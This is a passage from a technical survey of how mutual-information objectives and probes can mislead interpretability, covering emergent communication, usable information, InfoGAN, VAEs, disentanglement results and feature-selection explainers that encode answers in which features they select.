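Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of artificial agents to play simple games in which they could send each other messages. Some agents' messages carried information about what the sender would do next but had no effect on the other agent. Researchers who measured only the mutual information between an agent's messages and its own actions would have wrongly concluded that the agents were communicating.

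Measuring the information between one agent's message and the other's action can also fail, as in the XOR case. Lowe and colleagues describe a hypothetical game in which the payoffs change at random every round, one agent truthfully announces its move, and the other chooses the best reply. The reply depends on the message and the payoffs together. Over many rounds, each announcement precedes either reply equally often, so the measured information is zero even though the listener relies on every message. Lowe and colleagues instead recommend changing the message while holding the situation fixed, and measuring how much the listener's behaviour changes.

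The same problem arises when researchers use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a language model's activations. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to predict whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks were trained only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help them with the task. A probe could still read the tense of new sentences from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information about tense came from the networks' initial word vectors. When the researchers replaced those vectors with random ones, the probe's accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%.

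In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features read by a probe also affect a language model's answers. The probe detects whether a statement is true. To find which features it reads, they used a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into many features of which only a few are active at once. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features in both rankings changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

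The gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when the researchers chose the features using half the data and tested them on the other half. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because they had picked the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. The study covers one layer of one model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Still, the features most aligned with the probe were a poor guide to the ones that changed the model's answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that probing alone generally does not explain a model's mechanism.

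### Convention

The third gap concerns codes made of symbols that already have a meaning, such as words. In the earlier example of four equally likely pictures, the encoder could send "bus" for the cat, "cat" for the dog, "dog" for the car and "car" for the bus. A decoder trained alongside it would learn to draw a cat when it receives "bus", and so on. Every reconstruction would be perfect and the code would carry the full 2 bits, even though every word names the wrong picture.

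There are 24 ways to pair the four words one to one with the four pictures, and all of them get the same score. Every word is right in one of these pairings, every word is wrong in nine, and only some are right in the other 14. Those 14 may be the most misleading for somebody who checks a few messages and trusts the rest.

Swapping words is an invertible change of the code, so mathematically it is another relabelling. Nobody takes a rotated coordinate for a measurement of size, because it has no obvious meaning, but a false sentence is easy to read, and a reader who knows only English will believe it. A private code is a convention of this kind, and researchers have looked for them in natural language autoencoders.

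Treviso and Martins (2020) faced this problem in *The Explanation Game*, which treats explanation as a signalling game, the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 model of how conventions arise. An "explainer" picks words from a text, and a "layperson", usually a simple model, tries to infer from those words what a classifier predicted. The score is the fraction of texts on which the layperson's answer matches the classifier's. If the two train together, they can settle on a trivial protocol, such as using "the" to mean a positive prediction and "of" to mean a negative one. Treviso and Martins therefore banned such function words, usually hid the classifier's prediction from the explainer, and added a term to the objective that rewarded the explainer for predicting the classifier's internal state. They needed these measures because the communication score is just as high for a trivial protocol as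 for a genuine explanation.

### Limiting the decoder

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with encrypted messages. An enemy's intercepted messages may contain all the information in the original plans, since unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to anybody who can't. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors that the reader may use. The remaining uncertainty about Y, given a code Z, is the lowest average loss that any predictor f in the family achieves:

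H_V(Y|Z) = min over f in V of E[ −log f(y|z) ]

(Strictly, this is an infimum, since no single predictor may attain the minimum.) H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without the code, and usable information is the difference:

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

The family V must also allow a predictor to ignore the code, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, it equals the variance that linear regression explains, up to a scale factor. The decoder's limits are therefore part of the definition of usable information, whereas they only loosen the Barber–Agakov bound.

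Usable information, unlike mutual information, also depends on the direction of prediction, because Y may be easy to predict from Z while Z is hard to predict from Y. Processing can also create usable information. For example, decrypting a message adds no mutual information but makes the message much more useful to an ordinary reader. Usable information is also easier to measure if the family of predictors is simple enough. For linear predictors with bounded inputs and weights, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. This doesn't conflict with the limits on certifying mutual information, because those limits apply to a different quantity.

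Whether usable information narrows the relabelling gap depends on the family. These are the amounts that each version of the square code provides about size, with the variance of the prediction errors also fitted:

| What the predictor may use | Original code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| Any function of both coordinates | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| A linear function of both coordinates | 2 bits | 2 bits |
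| One coordinate only | 2 bits | 0.46 bits |

A linear predictor can undo a rotation, so allowing only linear predictors penalises encryption and other complicated scrambling but not rotation. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) make the general point in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that two codes can look different to a limited observer and identical to a more capable one. Only a predictor restricted to single coordinates reveals the rotation, and to use one, the researcher must name size as a factor in advance.

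Limiting the decoder does not solve the problem of unused information. In the duplicate-bit example, even the simplest predictor can copy X₂ to the output, so X₂ still has one full bit of usable information. The limit makes the XOR example worse, because a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability, can do no better than predict 50% every time. The usable information is therefore zero even when the regression receives both bits, although the model uses both. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) likewise warns that restricting the predictor may hide information that is present but hard to extract.

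Finding out what a model uses requires intervention. To test whether an algorithm describes a network, researchers can choose a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, change a variable through that map, and see whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. But this test needs a limit on how complex the map can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that with sufficiently complex maps, the test gave near-perfect results for every network tried, including ones that could not do the task. With linear maps, only the fully trained network came close.

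As for convention, a simple decoder can still learn a false dictionary. All 24 pairings of words and pictures are equally simple lookup tables, so a decoder family that contains all of them gives each code 2 bits. Training a fresh decoder on the same messages does not help, because it will learn the same dictionary. The meanings have to come from somewhere other than the encoder's messages. Suppose the reader can choose how far to trust a word's ordinary meaning, or ignore it, but cannot learn a new one. The truthful code gives this reader 2 bits. If the encoder swaps "cat" and "dog" but gets the vehicles right, the reader does best by giving the named object a probability of one half, and the usable information falls to 0.21 bits. It falls to zero if every word is wrong. A decoder built from a pretrained language model starts with roughly ordinary meanings, but joint training can change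 them.

### What a low score rules out

The best defence of mutual-information objectives is that they eliminate most bad codes. An encoder that can send any of four words for each of four pictures has 4⁴ = 256 possible rules. Only the 24 one-to-one pairings, which include the truthful code, carry 2 bits, so the objective eliminates the other 232 without any human judgement of what the words mean.

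This defence doesn't depend on the choice of decoder. If a code has only two messages for the four pictures, no reader can name the picture correctly more than half the time, whatever convention they use. Almudévar and Ortega apply the same reasoning to "stitching", in which a trained map feeds one network's code into the later layers of another. If the code lacks information that those layers need, a deterministic map cannot supply it. A low score therefore proves that the code is missing information, provided that the true information is low and not just a weak decoder's bound on it.

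Proponents have not generally claimed that a high score is enough. *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization* (2018), which introduced Deep InfoMax, reports that maximising information between the whole input and the code was often insufficient for learning useful representations. Information about local patches was more useful for classification, and information about the whole image was more useful for reconstruction. The method also constrains the statistical distribution of the code.

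How much information an explanation needs depends on its purpose. For example, an activation might hold ten independent fair bits, of which the later layers use only the first. Someone checking the activation for hidden information needs a code that carries all ten, because any omitted bit would go unexamined. Someone trying to explain a particular output needs only the first. A code that carries only the other nine scores 9 bits on I(h;Z) but explains nothing about the output, whereas a code that carries only the first scores 1 bit and includes everything in the activation that the output depends on.

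## Codes learned from data: InfoGAN, variational autoencoders and disentanglement

Two codes can carry the same information about a picture even when one is much easier to read than the other. Still, some methods that train on mutual information have produced codes whose individual numbers correspond to features such as the slant of a handwritten digit. Researchers disagreed about whether the objective caused this. They tested it mostly on simple images whose factors of variation, such as size, position and lighting, they already knew.

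### InfoGAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. A generator G turns random noise into images, and a discriminator D classifies images as real or generated. G learns to produce images that D classifies as real, but this training does not give each noise coordinate its own meaning. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) note in *InfoGAN* that a perfect generative model can have an arbitrarily bad internal representation.

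They split the generator's input into noise z and a short code c, drawn from a distribution that the designer chooses. For handwritten digits, c consisted of a ten-way category and two numbers between −1 and 1, alongside 62 noise variables. An ordinary GAN could produce the same range of images whatever the value of c, so InfoGAN adds a reward for the mutual information between c and the image. A third network, Q, predicts c from the image x = G(z,c), which gives Barber and Agakov's bound:

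I(c; G(z,c)) ≥ H(c) + E[log Q(c|x)]

Training maximizes this bound, weighted by λ, alongside the adversarial objective for G and D. Q adds negligible computation because it shares most of its layers with D.

InfoGAN recovers the code c from the generated image, whereas an autoencoder recovers the image from its code. The designer knows H(c), so we can calculate the value of the bound, which is not usually possible. For ten equally likely categories, H(c) is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, and the mutual information cannot be higher than that.

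On the MNIST digits, InfoGAN's bound quickly rose to about 2.30 nats. For comparison, Chen, Duan and colleagues trained an ordinary GAN with the same kind of code and a network Q trained to recover it, but did not reward the generator for making the code recoverable. They found little mutual information between the code and the images, and changing the category had no clear meaning, whereas in InfoGAN it usually changed the digit. After the researchers matched each category to a digit, InfoGAN's ten-way code classified MNIST digits with a 5% error rate, although training had used no labels.

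The bound alone doesn't explain that result. A generator that used the ten categories for ten stroke thicknesses would also reach 2.30 nats if Q could tell them apart. The match with digits must have come from the data, the networks and their training. The two continuous codes came to control the digit's slant and width, and the generator also adjusted details such as stroke thickness so that the digit still looked natural.

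In a dataset of rendered 3D faces, InfoGAN found codes for horizontal pose, vertical pose, lighting and face width. For each factor, Chen, Duan and colleagues published pictures from whichever of five runs most resembled the results of an earlier supervised method. They also used different training settings for different factors. The pictures therefore show that InfoGAN can find such codes, but not how often it does.

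InfoGAN trains Q only on generated images, each paired with the code that produced it, and no term in the objective measures how well Q describes real images. If the generator never draws a seven with a crossbar, Q is never trained on crossed sevens. The 5% error rate is useful evidence because it was measured on real digits, which the bound does not cover.

### Why a variational autoencoder can ignore its code

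A variational autoencoder (VAE), which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, does train on real images. Its encoder p(z|x) usually produces a noisy Gaussian code, as in the variational information bottleneck, and a decoder q(x|z) assigns a probability to the original image. (Papers on VAEs usually swap the letters p and q.) Training maximises

E[log q(x|z)] − E[KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) )]

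where r(z) is again a simple fixed distribution. This quantity is a lower bound on the average log-probability that the model gives to the data. Its left-hand term is the trainable part of Barber and Agakov's lower bound on I(X;Z), and its right-hand term is the upper bound on I(X;Z) that Alemi and colleagues used. The objective therefore rewards information in the code and charges for it at the same time.

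With a strong decoder, the penalty can cancel everything the objective gains from an informative code. The reconstruction term is at most −H(X|Z), which equals −H(X) + I(X;Z), and the penalty is at least I(X;Z), so the total can never exceed −H(X), however informative the code is. A decoder that models the data perfectly on its own reaches −H(X) even when the code is pure noise, because the penalty is then zero. An informative code can therefore at best match an uninformative one, and it scores lower if either bound is loose.

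Lotfi Rezaabad and Vishwanath (2019) studied this problem in *Learning Representations by Maximizing Mutual Information in Variational Autoencoders*. One of their decoders predicts each pixel from the code and the preceding pixels, so it can draw plausible digits while making little use of the code. A linear classifier identified only 30.5% of MNIST digits from the codes of a VAE with this decoder, compared with about 10% for guessing.

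Their remedy, InfoMax-VAE, adds a reward of α times I(X;Z), which a critic estimates from true and mismatched pairs. When α exceeds the weight on the KL penalty, the combined objective rewards codes that differ between inputs. It still penalises any mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and r(z), which keeps the codes from spreading without limit. With the pixel-by-pixel decoder, the classifier's accuracy rose to 43.35%.

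They also compared models on MNIST with convolutional networks and 20 code coordinates. A coordinate counts as active if its mean varies noticeably from one image to another. β-VAE is a variant with a heavier penalty on information:

| Model | Log-likelihood | Estimated information | KL penalty | Active coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | −82.96 | 2.63 | 18.39 | 10 |
| β-VAE | −123.34 | 1.80 | 5.25 | 13 |
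| InfoMax-VAE | −83.36 | 4.16 | 23.45 | 20 |

InfoMax-VAE activated every coordinate while barely reducing the likelihood. The information estimates are less reliable, because they come from MINE, which can overestimate or underestimate the true value. For the plain VAE, the KL penalty allows for up to seven times as much information as MINE estimated. InfoMax-VAE also trains on a closely related estimate, so it could score well partly by exploiting errors that the two estimators share. The classifier's accuracy doesn't have this problem, but it measures how useful a code is, not whether each coordinate has a meaning.

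### Charging for information, or for dependence

β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, multiplies the KL penalty by a number β greater than 1. It therefore pushes information in the opposite direction from InfoMax-VAE. Its purpose is disentanglement, a code in which each coordinate corresponds to one factor of variation in the data. The hope is that an encoder with a tight budget will describe the factors economically, one at a time.

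Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, asked which part of the penalty was responsible for β-VAE's successes. If r(z) treats the coordinates as independent, the penalty splits exactly into three terms:

E[KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) )] = I(X;Z) + KL( p(z) ‖ Πⱼ p(zⱼ) ) + Σⱼ KL( p(zⱼ) ‖ r(zⱼ) )

The middle term is the total correlation, which measures how far the coordinates depend on one another and is zero when they are independent. The final sum measures how far each coordinate, taken alone, departs from its fixed distribution. β-VAE multiplies all three terms by β. Chen, Li and colleagues' alternative, β-TCVAE, multiplies only the total correlation, so it can penalize dependence between coordinates more heavily without increasing the penalty on information.

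To test this, they needed a measure of disentanglement, so they proposed the mutual information gap (MIG). For each known factor, they found the two code coordinates that carry the most information about it, subtracted the smaller amount of information from the larger, and divided the difference by the factor's entropy. The MIG is the average of these values over all factors, and lies between 0 and 1.

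Suppose that a square is either small or large (A = 0 or 1) and either dark or light (B = 0 or 1), with all four combinations equally likely. Each factor has an entropy of one bit. A coordinate equal to A + B reveals A when it is 0 or 2, but half the time it is 1 and reveals nothing. It therefore carries half a bit about A, and by symmetry half a bit about B. The same is true of A − B. This gives:

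| Code | Size: best coordinate minus runner-up | Brightness: best coordinate minus runner-up | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, B) | 1 − 0 | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| (A, A + B) | 1 − 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 | 0.5 |
| (A + B, A − B) | 0.5 − 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 | 0 |
| (A, B, A) | 1 − 1 | 1 − 0 | 0.5 |

All four codes carry the full two bits about the square, so mutual information would rank them equally, but the MIG distinguishes them. It also penalises the last code for its duplicate coordinate, even though each coordinate is perfectly readable. Chen, Li and colleagues intended this, because they wanted compact codes. But calculating the MIG requires the true value of every factor, which a researcher with unlabelled data doesn't have.

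On simple shapes and rendered faces, β-TCVAE reached a higher median MIG than β-VAE and InfoGAN. Among β-TCVAE models, those with lower total correlation had higher MIGs. Removing the penalty on I(X;Z) made no significant difference, which suggests that the codes' readability did not depend on how much information they carried. Results also varied widely between runs. The better half of the β-TCVAE runs scored fairly well, but some of the others did poorly.

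Coordinates can be independent without being readable. The 45-degree rotation mixed the Gaussian factors size and brightness but left the coordinates independent, so penalising total correlation does not favour the readable version over the rotated one.

### The impossibility theorem

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this weakness extends beyond Gaussians. For any two or more independent continuous factors, there are infinitely many invertible transformations that make every new coordinate depend on every original factor but leave the joint distribution unchanged.

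Their proof builds the scrambling in steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which is uniformly distributed whatever the factor's original distribution was.
2. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a standard normal variable.
3. Rotate the resulting independent Gaussians so that every coordinate mixes all of them. Their joint distribution doesn't change.
4. Convert back to percentiles, and then to the original scales.

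A square at the 90th percentile for size and the 50th for brightness has standard normal values of 1.28 and 0. A 45-degree rotation turns both values into 0.91, which is the 82nd percentile. If the square then shrinks to median size with no change in brightness, both rotated coordinates fall to the 50th percentile, because each one mixes size and brightness.

Suppose a generator turns the true factors into images. A second generator that starts from the scrambled factors, unscrambles them and then applies the first generator produces exactly the same distribution of images. The images alone therefore provide no evidence about which set of factors is the real one. A learned code that is disentangled with respect to one set is entangled with respect to the other.

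Disentanglement is still possible under the theorem, but it depends on inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) that suit the dataset. InfoGAN's neat digit classes are compatible with this result, but they can't be credited to the information objective alone.

### Twelve thousand models

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues also tested the methods in practice. They trained β-VAE, β-TCVAE and four related methods on seven image datasets, with six regularisation strengths for each method and 50 random seeds for each setting, for a total of 12,600 models. (The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights.) All the models had the same network design and ten code coordinates. The researchers scored them on six measures of disentanglement, including the MIG.

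The methods' scores overlapped heavily, and none was consistently better than the others. On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in the scores, regularisation strength explained another 22%, and the remaining 41% was due to the seed. Because of the seed, a run with bad settings often beat one with good settings. The researchers concluded that seeds and hyperparameters mattered more than the choice of objective.

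This variation matters more because picking out the good runs requires knowing the true factors. Reconstruction error and other scores that need no labels showed no clear pattern that would identify them. The researchers then tried reusing the settings that had scored best elsewhere. When the dataset and measure stayed the same, these settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% when the dataset was random, and to 54.9%, only slightly better than chance, when the measure was random as well.

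They also found a problem with how people use these codes. The penalties apply to the sampled code, but researchers normally read the encoder's mean. As regularisation increased, the total correlation of the sampled codes generally fell, while that of the means generally rose, so stronger penalties did not usually make the codes that researchers read more independent.

The study covered only six strengths per method, mostly on toy-like images, and did not include InfoGAN. It found no reliable evidence that disentangled codes let a classifier learn from fewer examples, but it did not test whether people understand such codes better. The journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures do not always count the same codes as disentangled.

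### What extra information makes possible

Between 2018 and 2020, several groups proved that the factors are identifiable (recoverable in principle) if the learner gets more than single images. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) used pairs of images that share some factors but not others, such as two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm, without telling the learner which factors changed.

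Pairs help because scrambling spreads a change in one factor across several coordinates. If two squares differ only in brightness, their readable codes differ in one coordinate and their rotated codes in both. A model that must encode each pair with no more changed coordinates than changed factors therefore can't use the rotated code. The theorem assumes continuous factors, a smooth and invertible relation between factors and images, unlimited data and a known number of changed factors. The sets of shared factors must also vary enough from pair to pair to single out each factor. The learned coordinates then match the true factors one to one, though in an unknown order and each on an unknown scale.

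Their practical method is a modified VAE. For each pair of images, it compares the encoder's two distributions coordinate by coordinate. If the distributions for a coordinate are similar, it treats that coordinate as shared and replaces both with an average, which forces the two images to have the same value there. The method estimates how many factors changed, so users don't have to specify the number.

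The researchers compared 6,000 models trained on pairs with 9,000 trained on single images, across five datasets. The models trained on pairs were clearly more disentangled and mostly did best with β = 1, the ordinary VAE penalty. For these models, reconstruction loss was good enough to choose between runs without labels. The result has limited generality because the researchers made the pairs by resampling the known factors of existing datasets and left datasets with unobserved factors to future work.

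Pairing is one kind of weak supervision, which means training with hints that fall short of full labels. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) analysed when such hints are enough for disentanglement. They considered labels for some of the factors, pairs known to match on a factor, and pairs ranked by a factor.

Another approach uses an auxiliary variable u that is observed along with each data point, such as the time of recording. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, train a classifier to distinguish real pairs of data and u from pairs in which u has been randomised. A mutual-information critic performs much the same task. Their framework builds on proofs that solving such a contrastive task can recover the underlying factors when the data have the right structure.

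*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to VAEs. It showed that a VAE with any fixed distribution r(z) is unidentifiable, a result that covers all the variants above. It then let the distribution depend on u, with the factors independent for each value of u.

Suppose that size has a variance of 4 in the morning and 1 in the afternoon, while brightness has the reverse. After a 45-degree rotation, the two coordinates have a covariance of +1.5 in the morning and −1.5 in the afternoon. These cancel over the whole day, but anyone who knows the time can tell that the rotated coordinates are not independent. If the two variances were equal and only the averages changed between morning and afternoon, the rotation could not be detected. Khemakhem and colleagues' result has a similar exception. When roughly only the means change with u,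 the method may recover the factors only up to a linear mixture. Otherwise it can often recover each factor separately, again in an unknown order and on an unknown scale.

Even with these guarantees, someone still has to name the coordinates, usually by varying one and looking at the resulting images. The names describe how the images vary, but a classifier trained on the same images may use some or none of those factors.

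## Explainers that select input features, and how the selection can carry the answer

An objective for explaining a classifier has to involve the classifier's output as well as the data. A feature selector's objective does this, but the selector can also convey the output through its choice of features, whatever their values.

### L2X and INVASE

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced L2X, a selector that can explain any trained classifier. The user chooses a number k, and L2X picks k features of each input, such as ten words of a film review. The aim is to maximise I(X_S;Y), where Y is the classifier's output and not the correct label. Training involves two new networks and repeats four steps:

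1. A selector reads the whole input and gives every feature a weight.
2. The program draws up to k features at random, favouring those with high weights, and sets the rest to zero.
3. A predictor receives the result and outputs a probability for each possible answer.
4. The program compares these probabilities with the classifier's own probabilities for the full input, and adjusts both networks to bring the two closer.

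The fourth step maximises Barber and Agakov's bound, with the classifier's output as the thing to recover:

I(X_S;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(Y|X_S)]

The classifier stays fixed, so H(Y) is constant. A random draw has no gradient, so during training L2X replaces it with a smooth approximation, the Gumbel-softmax trick, which turns the weights into random numbers close to 0 or 1. Once trained, the selector takes the k features with the largest weights. It explains an input in one pass through the network, whereas the older methods LIME and Kernel SHAP query the classifier thousands of times.

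Chen, Song and colleagues first tested L2X on synthetic data with known relevant features. In one dataset, the label depended on the product of two features, neither informative alone, as in the earlier XOR example. L2X ranked this pair as highly as the best of five other methods.

Chen, Song and colleagues then explained the predictions of a network that classified film reviews with 90% accuracy. When they gave this network only the ten words L2X had selected, with the rest of the review blanked out, its prediction matched its original one on 90.8% of reviews. They call this measure post-hoc accuracy, and it uses the original network, not the predictor trained alongside the selector. For another network, which classified images of threes and eights, post-hoc accuracy was 95.8% with four patches out of 49. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the review network 84.4% of the time,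 excluding reviews whose selected words seemed neutral, compared with 83.3% for people who read whole reviews.

INVASE (Jinsung Yoon, James Jordon and Mihaela van der Schaar, 2019) decides separately whether to select each feature, with a penalty for each one selected, so the number of selected features can vary between inputs. It also trains a network on the full input and subtracts that network's score from the predictor's, which makes the gradients less noisy without changing the best solution. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that L2X and INVASE solve the same basic problem and share a flaw that comes from training the selector and predictor together.

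### An answer in one pixel

The predictor receives both the positions and the values of the selected features, and it trains only on inputs that the selector has masked. The objective does not prevent the two networks from using the positions as a code for the answer.

Jethani and colleagues proved that, in a simple case, the best solution never selects more than one feature. In this case, the input fully determines the answer, there are at least as many features as possible answers, the objective's penalty grows with the number of features selected, and the predictor can distinguish a masked feature from a real value.

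The proof is a counting argument. With D features, there are D ways to select one, so each of the K possible answers can have its own feature if K ≤ D. The selector computes the answer from the whole input and selects the matching feature. The predictor maps that feature's position to the answer without using the feature's value. Its predictions are already perfect, so selecting more features would only increase the penalty.

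When the input leaves some uncertainty about the answer, the same trick can convey probabilities. One pattern of selected features might mean "70% likely to be a cat" and another "90% likely to be a dog". The number of patterns limits how finely the code can distinguish such estimates, but it is usually enormous:

| Selection | Possible selections | Capacity of the choice | Needed to name the answer |
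|---|---|---|---|
| One of 784 pixels, for ten digits | 784 | 9.6 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Four of 49 patches, for three or eight | 211,876 | 17.7 bits | 1 bit |
| Ten of 400 words, for a positive or negative review | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 64.5 bits | 1 bit |

The capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible selections. If S is the choice of features and X_S their values, the information available to the predictor is

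I(S,X_S;Y) = I(S;Y) + I(X_S;Y|S)

The choice of features alone, measured by I(S;Y), can account for all of the explanation's information about Y. Limiting an explanation to a few features does not prevent this, because the choice of even one pixel can carry almost three times the information needed to identify a digit.

Jethani and colleagues found such a code on MNIST. They trained explainers on the digit labels and looked for the smallest number of pixels that kept accuracy within five percentage points of the 97.8% scored by a network that saw whole images. L2X needed only one pixel, from which its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits. A black-or-white pixel holds at most one bit, so its value cannot distinguish ten digits that reliably, and the selector had to classify the digit itself and encode the result in its choice of pixel.

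### Missing control-flow features

Joint training can also hide features that matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. If a patient's level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging is the most useful evidence. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. Troponin is a control-flow feature because it determines which other features are relevant.

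An explainer that shows the heart scan of one patient and the chest X-ray of another reveals each patient's troponin result without selecting it. A second lemma generalises this to any process that works like a decision tree, with a different set of features at the end of each branch. A selector can include the features used to choose the branch, or only those at its end. The predictor does equally well in both cases because it can identify the branch from the set it receives. The shorter selection incurs a smaller penalty, so the best solution leaves out every feature that only helps to choose a branch.

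L2X's original experiments included a dataset with a switch of this kind, and L2X did better on it than the five other methods tested. Chen, Song and colleagues measured success by the median rank of the five relevant features, including the switch. The best possible median is 3, but a selector that ranked the switch last and the other four first would also score 3, so the test could not detect that the switch had been left out.

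### EVAL-X and REAL-X

Jethani and colleagues wanted to score an explanation by the feature values it shows, so they needed a predictor that could not learn to infer the answer from which features the selector chose. They trained their evaluator, EVAL-X, on random masks that keep or hide each feature with equal probability. These masks are independent of the input, so they contain no information about the answer. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, EVAL-X learns p(y|x_R), the true probability of each answer given the values of any fixed set of features R.

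When EVAL-X classified the digits from L2X's single pixels, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about as good as guessing. The exact figure is less certain than the large drop, because EVAL-X had practically no training on single pixels. A random mask on a 784-pixel image keeps about 392 pixels and almost never fewer than 350. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on smaller problems with 11 features, where they could train a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets. EVAL-X's scores were never more than 0.03 below those of the separate models, on a measure of classification quality that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1.

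REAL-X builds the same idea into an explainer. Its predictor trains only on random masks, while its selector learns to choose few features that still let this predictor give the right answer. The selector cannot teach the predictor a code, because the predictor never learns from its selections. For comparison, the researchers also built BASE-X, which uses REAL-X's optimisation method but trains the two networks jointly. These are the results on MNIST:

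| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X shows that the separate predictor accounted for most of the improvement. BASE-X identified some ones and sevens by selecting few or no pixels, whereas REAL-X tended to select pixels along the digit or in places that distinguish it from other digits. The comparison favours REAL-X because its predictor and EVAL-X are trained in the same way. Its accuracy still dropped by seven points under EVAL-X, probably because the selector had learned to exploit errors specific to its own predictor.

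The researchers tested control flow on three synthetic datasets with 11 features, one of which acted as the switch. The first column of figures below gives the share of cases in which each method selected the switch. The second gives the false discovery rate, the share of selected features that were irrelevant. Each cell lists the three datasets in order:

| Method | Switch selected (%) | False discovery rate (%) |
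|---|---|---|
| L2X | 24.3, 31.2, 61.5 | 22.0, 20.2, 19.0 |
| INVASE | 41.1, 47.2, 37.6 | 1.3, 3.1, 1.1 |
| BASE-X | 35.0, 24.5, 27.2 | 1.3, 1.6, 1.1 |
| REAL-X | 100, 100, 100 | 10.7, 6.3, 2.6 |

REAL-X needs to select the switch because its predictor cannot infer it from a random mask. REAL-X also has a higher false discovery rate than INVASE or BASE-X, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to having to predict well from random selections. According to the lemma, the joint methods should never select the switch at the optimum. Jethani and colleagues attribute the exceptions to incomplete training in INVASE and to a k large enough to include the switch without penalty in L2X.

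Ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the omissions. On the first dataset, INVASE's own predictor scored 71.3% and REAL-X's scored 70.1%. Under EVAL-X, REAL-X scored higher, with 68.6% against 66.8% for INVASE.

The last experiment used chest X-rays, half of them showing an enlarged heart. L2X's own predictor was right 75.0% of the time, but EVAL-X's accuracy on L2X's selections was 54.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For each of 50 X-rays, two radiologists then ranked the methods' selections, shown in random order, by whether they provided enough information for a diagnosis, with ties allowed. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. The ranking is a useful check because it does not depend on EVAL-X, but the radiologists judged what a doctor would need to see, and a network might detect an enlarged heart in some other way.

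### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned these examples into a general definition. Let v be a set of features, a their values, and E_v an indicator that equals 1 when the explainer selects exactly v. An explanation is encoding if, with some positive probability, it has a v and a for which

p(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ p(y | x_v = a)

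An explainer is encoding when knowing that it chose these features changes the probability of the answer, even for someone who already knows their values. This can happen only if the choice also depends on something other than those values, and that something is informative about the answer. An explainer that always selects the same features is therefore never encoding, and neither is one that chooses between features by a coin toss unrelated to the answer.

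The definition covers the single pixel and the missing troponin result, as well as a subtler case from film reviews. Suppose a review says that the writer had a terrible day and found the film "not great". An explainer could infer the verdict from "not great" but select "terrible", which describes the day, because that word by itself is a stronger sign of a negative review.

Puli and colleagues proved that only non-encoding explanations can reach EVAL-X's highest possible score. But an explanation may need several features to reach it, and users often want fewer. Below the maximum, EVAL-X can prefer an encoding explanation to one that is not. Their example has three independent fair bits, a, b and c. The answer matches a with 90% probability when c is 1, and matches b with 90% probability when c is 0. These are the average log-probabilities of the correct answer, in nats, with higher being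 better:

| Features shown | Encoding? | Predictor that knows the selection rule | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, with a if c = 1 or b if c = 0 | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | Yes | −0.33 | −0.44 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

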